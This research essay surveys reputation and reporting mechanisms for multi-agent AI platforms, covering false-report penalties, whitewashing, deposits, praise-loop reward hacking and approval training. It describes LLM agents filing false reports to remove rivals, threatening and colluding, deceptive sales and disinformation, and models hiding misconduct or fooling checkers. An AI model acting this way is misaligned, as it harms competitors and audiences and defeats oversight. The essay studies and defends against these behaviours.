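Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. In some runs, the bad agents were copies of a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved the three settings or reporting. The good agents were copies trained on sound advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain any difference between the two. In other runs, the bad agents got an aggressive prompt instead of this training. The mildest version told them to win at all costs, a second hinted that the enforcement system could remove competitors, and a third explicitly told them to use reports to remove competitors.

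The simplest mechanism removed an agent as soon as it was reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke norms far more often than the good ones, even though their prompts told them to follow the norms. In the marketing and chatbot settings, their reports were also false much more often. One agent decided to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents disappeared from these two settings nearly as fast as bad ones, so the mechanism was almost useless.

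In the fishing setting, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the abuse is strategic. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, but a fishing agent gains most when the agent removed is one that takes too many fish. Part of the difference may also reflect how common violations were. In samples of transcripts, a stricter judge found violations by 70% of fishing agents and 38% of marketing agents, so even a random accusation was more likely to be true in fishing. But the judge also found violations by 62% of chatbot agents, so this can't be the whole explanation.

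Agents with aggressive prompts were less selective. Even those told only to win filed many false reports in the fishing setting, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

The results with fine-tuned agents held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing setting, false reports increased when the researchers doubled the bad training data to 20,000 examples. The number of competitors made no clear difference. A few bad agents also threatened to report rivals or asked others to report a third agent. Even accurate reports can worsen a conflict, as they did with Anchor in CoordX World.

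### Weighing a report by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has a small language model read the target's recent actions, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire makes the same check, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives every reporter a reputation. It checks a target only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3.
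- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report lowers the reporter's reputation more heavily.

A reporter with v valid reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

With f false reports, the penalty is f under RepVote and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) under EscRepVote. An intermediate version has a penalty of 3f. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. Suppose an agent has filed 5 valid reports and 10 false ones:

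| How false reports count | Penalty | Reputation | Further reports needed to trigger a check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 | 7/18 = 0.39 | 2 |
| Threefold | 30 | 7/38 = 0.18 | 4 |
| Escalating | 165 | 7/173 = 0.04 | 17 |

An agent can report the same target only once per round, so an agent with a reputation of 0.04 couldn't trigger a check by itself in a 15-round run.

The escalating penalty is a defence against reputation laundering, in which an agent files true reports to offset false ones. Under RepVote's equal weights, two valid reports offset each false one, so an agent can keep its starting reputation while a third of its reports are false. With threefold weights, it needs 6 valid reports for each false one. With escalating penalties, it needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 36 to offset three. Out of 300 reports, an agent that keeps its reputation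 at 2/3 or above can make at most 100 false reports under equal weights, 42 under threefold weights and 9 under escalating penalties.

The same penalty eventually hurts honest agents too. The reputation of a reporter that is wrong 5% of the time is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200, and it keeps declining. The decline hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would have to forgive old mistakes.

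To score the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of norm-breakers that each had removed against the share of compliant agents it had removed. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. "Fine-tuned" and the three prompts refer to the bad agents:

| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
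|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
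| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports did better than the naive mechanism in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other. EscRepVote was the most dependable mechanism. It came first or second in 11 cases, never scored below 1.77, and usually needed less checking than Checked.

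Still, EscRepVote came first in only four cases. Backfire did better in five of the six cases where the prompt hinted at abuse or ordered it. Agents with those prompts filed so many false reports that Backfire soon removed them, whereas EscRepVote only discounted their reports and left the agents in place until someone else reported them. Backfire fails when good agents make mistakes or the checking model wrongly rejects their reports, because it then removes good agents too. It did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbot agents.

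Plain checking did best in the marketing and chatbot settings when bad agents were told only to win. RepVote did best against fine-tuned fishing agents, whose reports were mostly true. Small differences in the table mean little, because EscRepVote's score against fine-tuned marketing agents changed from 2.76 to 3.40 when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with fewer runs.

These mechanisms work mainly by removing agents. The agents saw a list of who had been removed, but they were not told whether their own reports had passed the check, and their weights never changed. The results therefore show that a system can protect itself from false accusers, but not that it can teach them to be honest. The results also depend on the checking model, which a clever agent might learn to fool. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such attacks.

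### Starting again under a new name

Agents that Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms removed could not return. On an open platform, an agent's owner could simply register it again. Under EscRepVote, a new name would raise the reputation of the agent in the example from 0.04 to 0.67, and its next report would trigger a check again. Escaping a bad record in this way is called whitewashing, and it pays when

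value of a fresh record − value of the old record > cost of a new identity

In one version of the donation game, helping gives the recipient b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper. Everyone helps partners in good standing, and newcomers start in good standing. If new names are free, an agent can refuse to help every time, change its name and earn 5 per round, while honest agents earn 4. A fee of more than 1 for each new name would make this unprofitable. The fee also limits how severe any punishment can be, because an agent facing a loss larger than the fee will pay for a new name instead.

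A platform could start newcomers in bad standing so that agents with bad reputations gain nothing by changing their names. But honest newcomers would then miss out on help until they earned a good label.

Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, include whitewashing in a model of communities whose members do one another favours. Reputations run from 0 to L. A member moves up one level each time it follows the norm and drops to 0 for breaking it. In the basic version, newcomers start at L, so a member at a lower level could benefit from a new account. The researchers then drop this assumption and look for norms that give members no reason to whitewash.

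Their model also shows why an honest agent might want a new name. Suppose L is 3, 2% of reports are wrong and 5% of members are replaced each round. Even if everybody always follows the norm, about 5.3% of members are below the top level at any time, all because of mistaken reports. If others treat them worse as a result, a new name is the quickest way to escape that treatment. A platform that makes names expensive therefore also needs a way to correct mistaken reports.

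In human markets, sellers find it fairly hard to start again under a new identity. According to *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), platforms can require verified payment details or business credentials, and a dishonest seller may face legal action. Even so, economists have long worried that reputation disciplines people less when they can easily replace their identities, and the paper cites Friedman and Resnick (2001) as part of the literature that makes this argument.

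Software agents make the problem worse because their owners can create and run many of them automatically. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier that customers can attach ratings to. But the standard does not tie the identifier to a known person or company, so an owner can abandon one identifier and create another. An owner could also use extra identities to praise its own agent, a tactic that Gatta and colleagues leave out of their model.

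### Deposits that an agent can lose

Gatta and colleagues ask when reputation alone can keep an agent honest. In their model, customers entrust an agent with an amount v per period, which grows with the agent's average rating and the length of its record. The agent can earn a fee f on each unit, or steal a share θ and start again at a cost K. The platform may also demand a deposit of s for each unit and keep it if the agent steals. Stealing pays when

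(θ − s)v − K + value of starting again > (f − as)v − effort + value of the current record

Here *a* is what each unit of deposit could have earned elsewhere, effort is the cost of providing good service, and both values are discounted future income.

Suppose an agent handles 100 per period and earns a 10% fee if it is honest. It can instead steal 80% of what it handles, but must then pay 10 to start again. It spends nothing on effort and has posted no deposit. Stealing brings in 70 now, and honesty brings in 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an honest agent's future fees are worth 90. If starting again is worth 20, a thief gives up 70 in future income to gain 60 now, so honesty is better. If the agent can rebuild its reputation faster, so that starting again is worth 40, it gives up only 50, and stealing is better.

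A deposit can fill this gap. With a at 0.05, a deposit of 20 for every 100 handled makes the two choices equal, even if starting again is still worth 40. If the agent cared only about the current period, the deposit would have to be much larger:

s = (θ − f − K/v) / (1 − a) = (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

Reputation and deposits therefore complement each other, and the better an agent's record is protected, the less money the platform has to lock up.

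A good reputation can also make stealing more tempting. In this example, with no deposit, the immediate advantage of stealing is −3 when the agent handles 10 per period and +60 when it handles 100. An agent with more business also has more future income to lose, but Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the gain from theft grows faster than that loss. An agent with a long record of honesty may therefore still steal, because that record may have led customers to entrust it with enough to make theft worthwhile.

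Banning a thief's old identity can still be useful. If an established agent keeps its name after a theft, its rating falls, but its long history continues to attract customers. Gatta and colleagues show that, for a given value of future business, theft is at least as tempting when the thief keeps its old name as when it has to start from nothing. Taking a new name helps a thief only if the new name is better than the damaged old one.

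Deposits have drawbacks too. They lower honest agents' income and may reduce their effort. Somebody also has to decide when an agent has misbehaved, and rivals have even more reason to file a false report if it can make an agent lose its deposit. In the model, the agent already knows its best choice, but an actual learner might have to steal several times before discovering that stealing doesn't pay.

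*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a different defence for agents that jointly decide what to add to a knowledge base. Newcomers have the lowest voting weight and cannot review others' work until they have built a record, so a banned agent gains little influence by returning under a new name. The system also has to enforce its sanctions directly, because many agents keep no memory between sessions and may not know they were sanctioned.

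In simulations with 100 agents, Johnson compared the protocol with simple majority voting. Under the protocol, 82.6% of accepted material deserved acceptance, compared with 79.1% under majority voting. With more unreliable agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 percentage points in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Having agents commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's added more than 8 points in both cases. The simulations never triggered the graduated sanctions, and Johnson left a full study of attacks for later work, so we don't know how well the protocol would withstand agents that keep changing their names.

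Johnson gives newcomers little weight, which discourages whitewashing but also makes their honest reports easy to ignore. Ye and Steinhardt instead give newcomers a reputation of 2/3, which lets the system respond from the first round. This was essential in their experiments because every agent started as a newcomer.

### Collecting praise without finishing the task

A learner can exploit feedback even when the people giving it are sincere. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path into the house, and praises it for every step towards the door. The owner is telling the dog that each step was correct, but a dog that treats praise as reward can keep stepping back and then forward to get more praise, and never enter the house.

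Suppose a learner earns 1 for each step toward a house, 0 for each step away and 1 for entering, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a learner next to the door gets 1 by going in, but walking back and forth forever gets it 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7.

In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give feedback that a learner could exploit. Participants watched cartoon dogs make single moves on a small grid with a path, a garden and a house, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop of moves that a dog could gain net reward by repeating. Many praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, but another large group praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

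In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one simulated dog for ten "days" of up to ten steps. Some dogs maximised reward, while others used feedback as evidence about what their trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising dogs kept collecting praise along the path. Their trainers did not respond by praising them less, and those whose dogs planned ahead gave slightly more praise than the rest.

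A learner that treats feedback as evidence starts with a list of policies the trainer might have in mind. It then updates the probability of each:

P(policy given the feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback if the trainer wants that policy)

Praise for a step to the right makes policies that go right from that square more probable. The praise has no value in itself, so the agent gains nothing by returning for more praise.

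Trainers could also prevent loops by changing their feedback. In the example, punishing each backward step by more than 0.9 would cancel the praise for the next step forward. Simulated trainers that punished backward steps and gave rewards only at the door taught every type of learner that Ho and colleagues tried. People seldom did this on their own, so changing the learner is probably easier than retraining its users.

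Another remedy is to make the learner discount future rewards more heavily. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked people to teach Q-learners to walk to a door from any of four tiles in a row. An ideal teacher would need about 11 steps on average, whatever the learner's learning rate and discount factor. People taught best when the learning rate was high and the discount factor was low, though still less efficiently than the ideal teacher. Showing them how their feedback would change the learner's estimates helped only a little.

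In the dog example, the loop stops being worthwhile when the discount factor γ is below about 0.62. But lowering γ to prevent praise loops may also weaken the agent's other reasons to behave well, because delayed fines and the loss of a good reputation deter a learner less when γ is low.

Chuang and colleagues also show that a simple learner that uses feedback as evidence is equivalent to a Q-learner with γ = 0. A designer might avoid the conflict by making the agent ignore future praise but discount its other rewards as usual, though neither study tests this. Such a learner would also have to trust its teachers, and a false accuser could easily mislead it.

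### Winning approval by deceiving the audience

Audience approval is a form of reputation, and companies have an obvious reason to train models to win it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what else a language model learns when its training rewards approval. El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

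For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, explained what they thought of each and chose one. Under one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. Under the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new items, and had GPT-4o look for deception and other harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

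| Task and type of deception | Model | Gain in win rate (points above 50%) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
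| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The small share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose too. These increases occurred even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

The audience saw only the two messages, not the facts behind them, so it could not reliably penalise invented claims. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news story had reported at least 78.

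The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts and amounts to about three more false posts per hundred. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama trained with text feedback, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, from Qwen trained with the other method.

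In El and Zou's experiment, training models for approval increased measured harm in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, but deception and approval did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts won more approval while becoming less deceptive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deception caused the gains in approval.

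At least some of the gain carried over to people. Participants compared product pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). El and Zou did not run a similar test for the other two tasks.

El and Zou call for stronger governance and better incentives but don't test a remedy. Ye and Steinhardt come closest to testing one, in a marketing experiment that uses El and Zou's product descriptions and simulated users and adds a ban on deceptive claims. Using checked reports to remove dishonest advertisers was more accurate than chance, but no model learned from the results of the checks. Adding those results to the training reward might make a model more honest, but penalising detected misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it.
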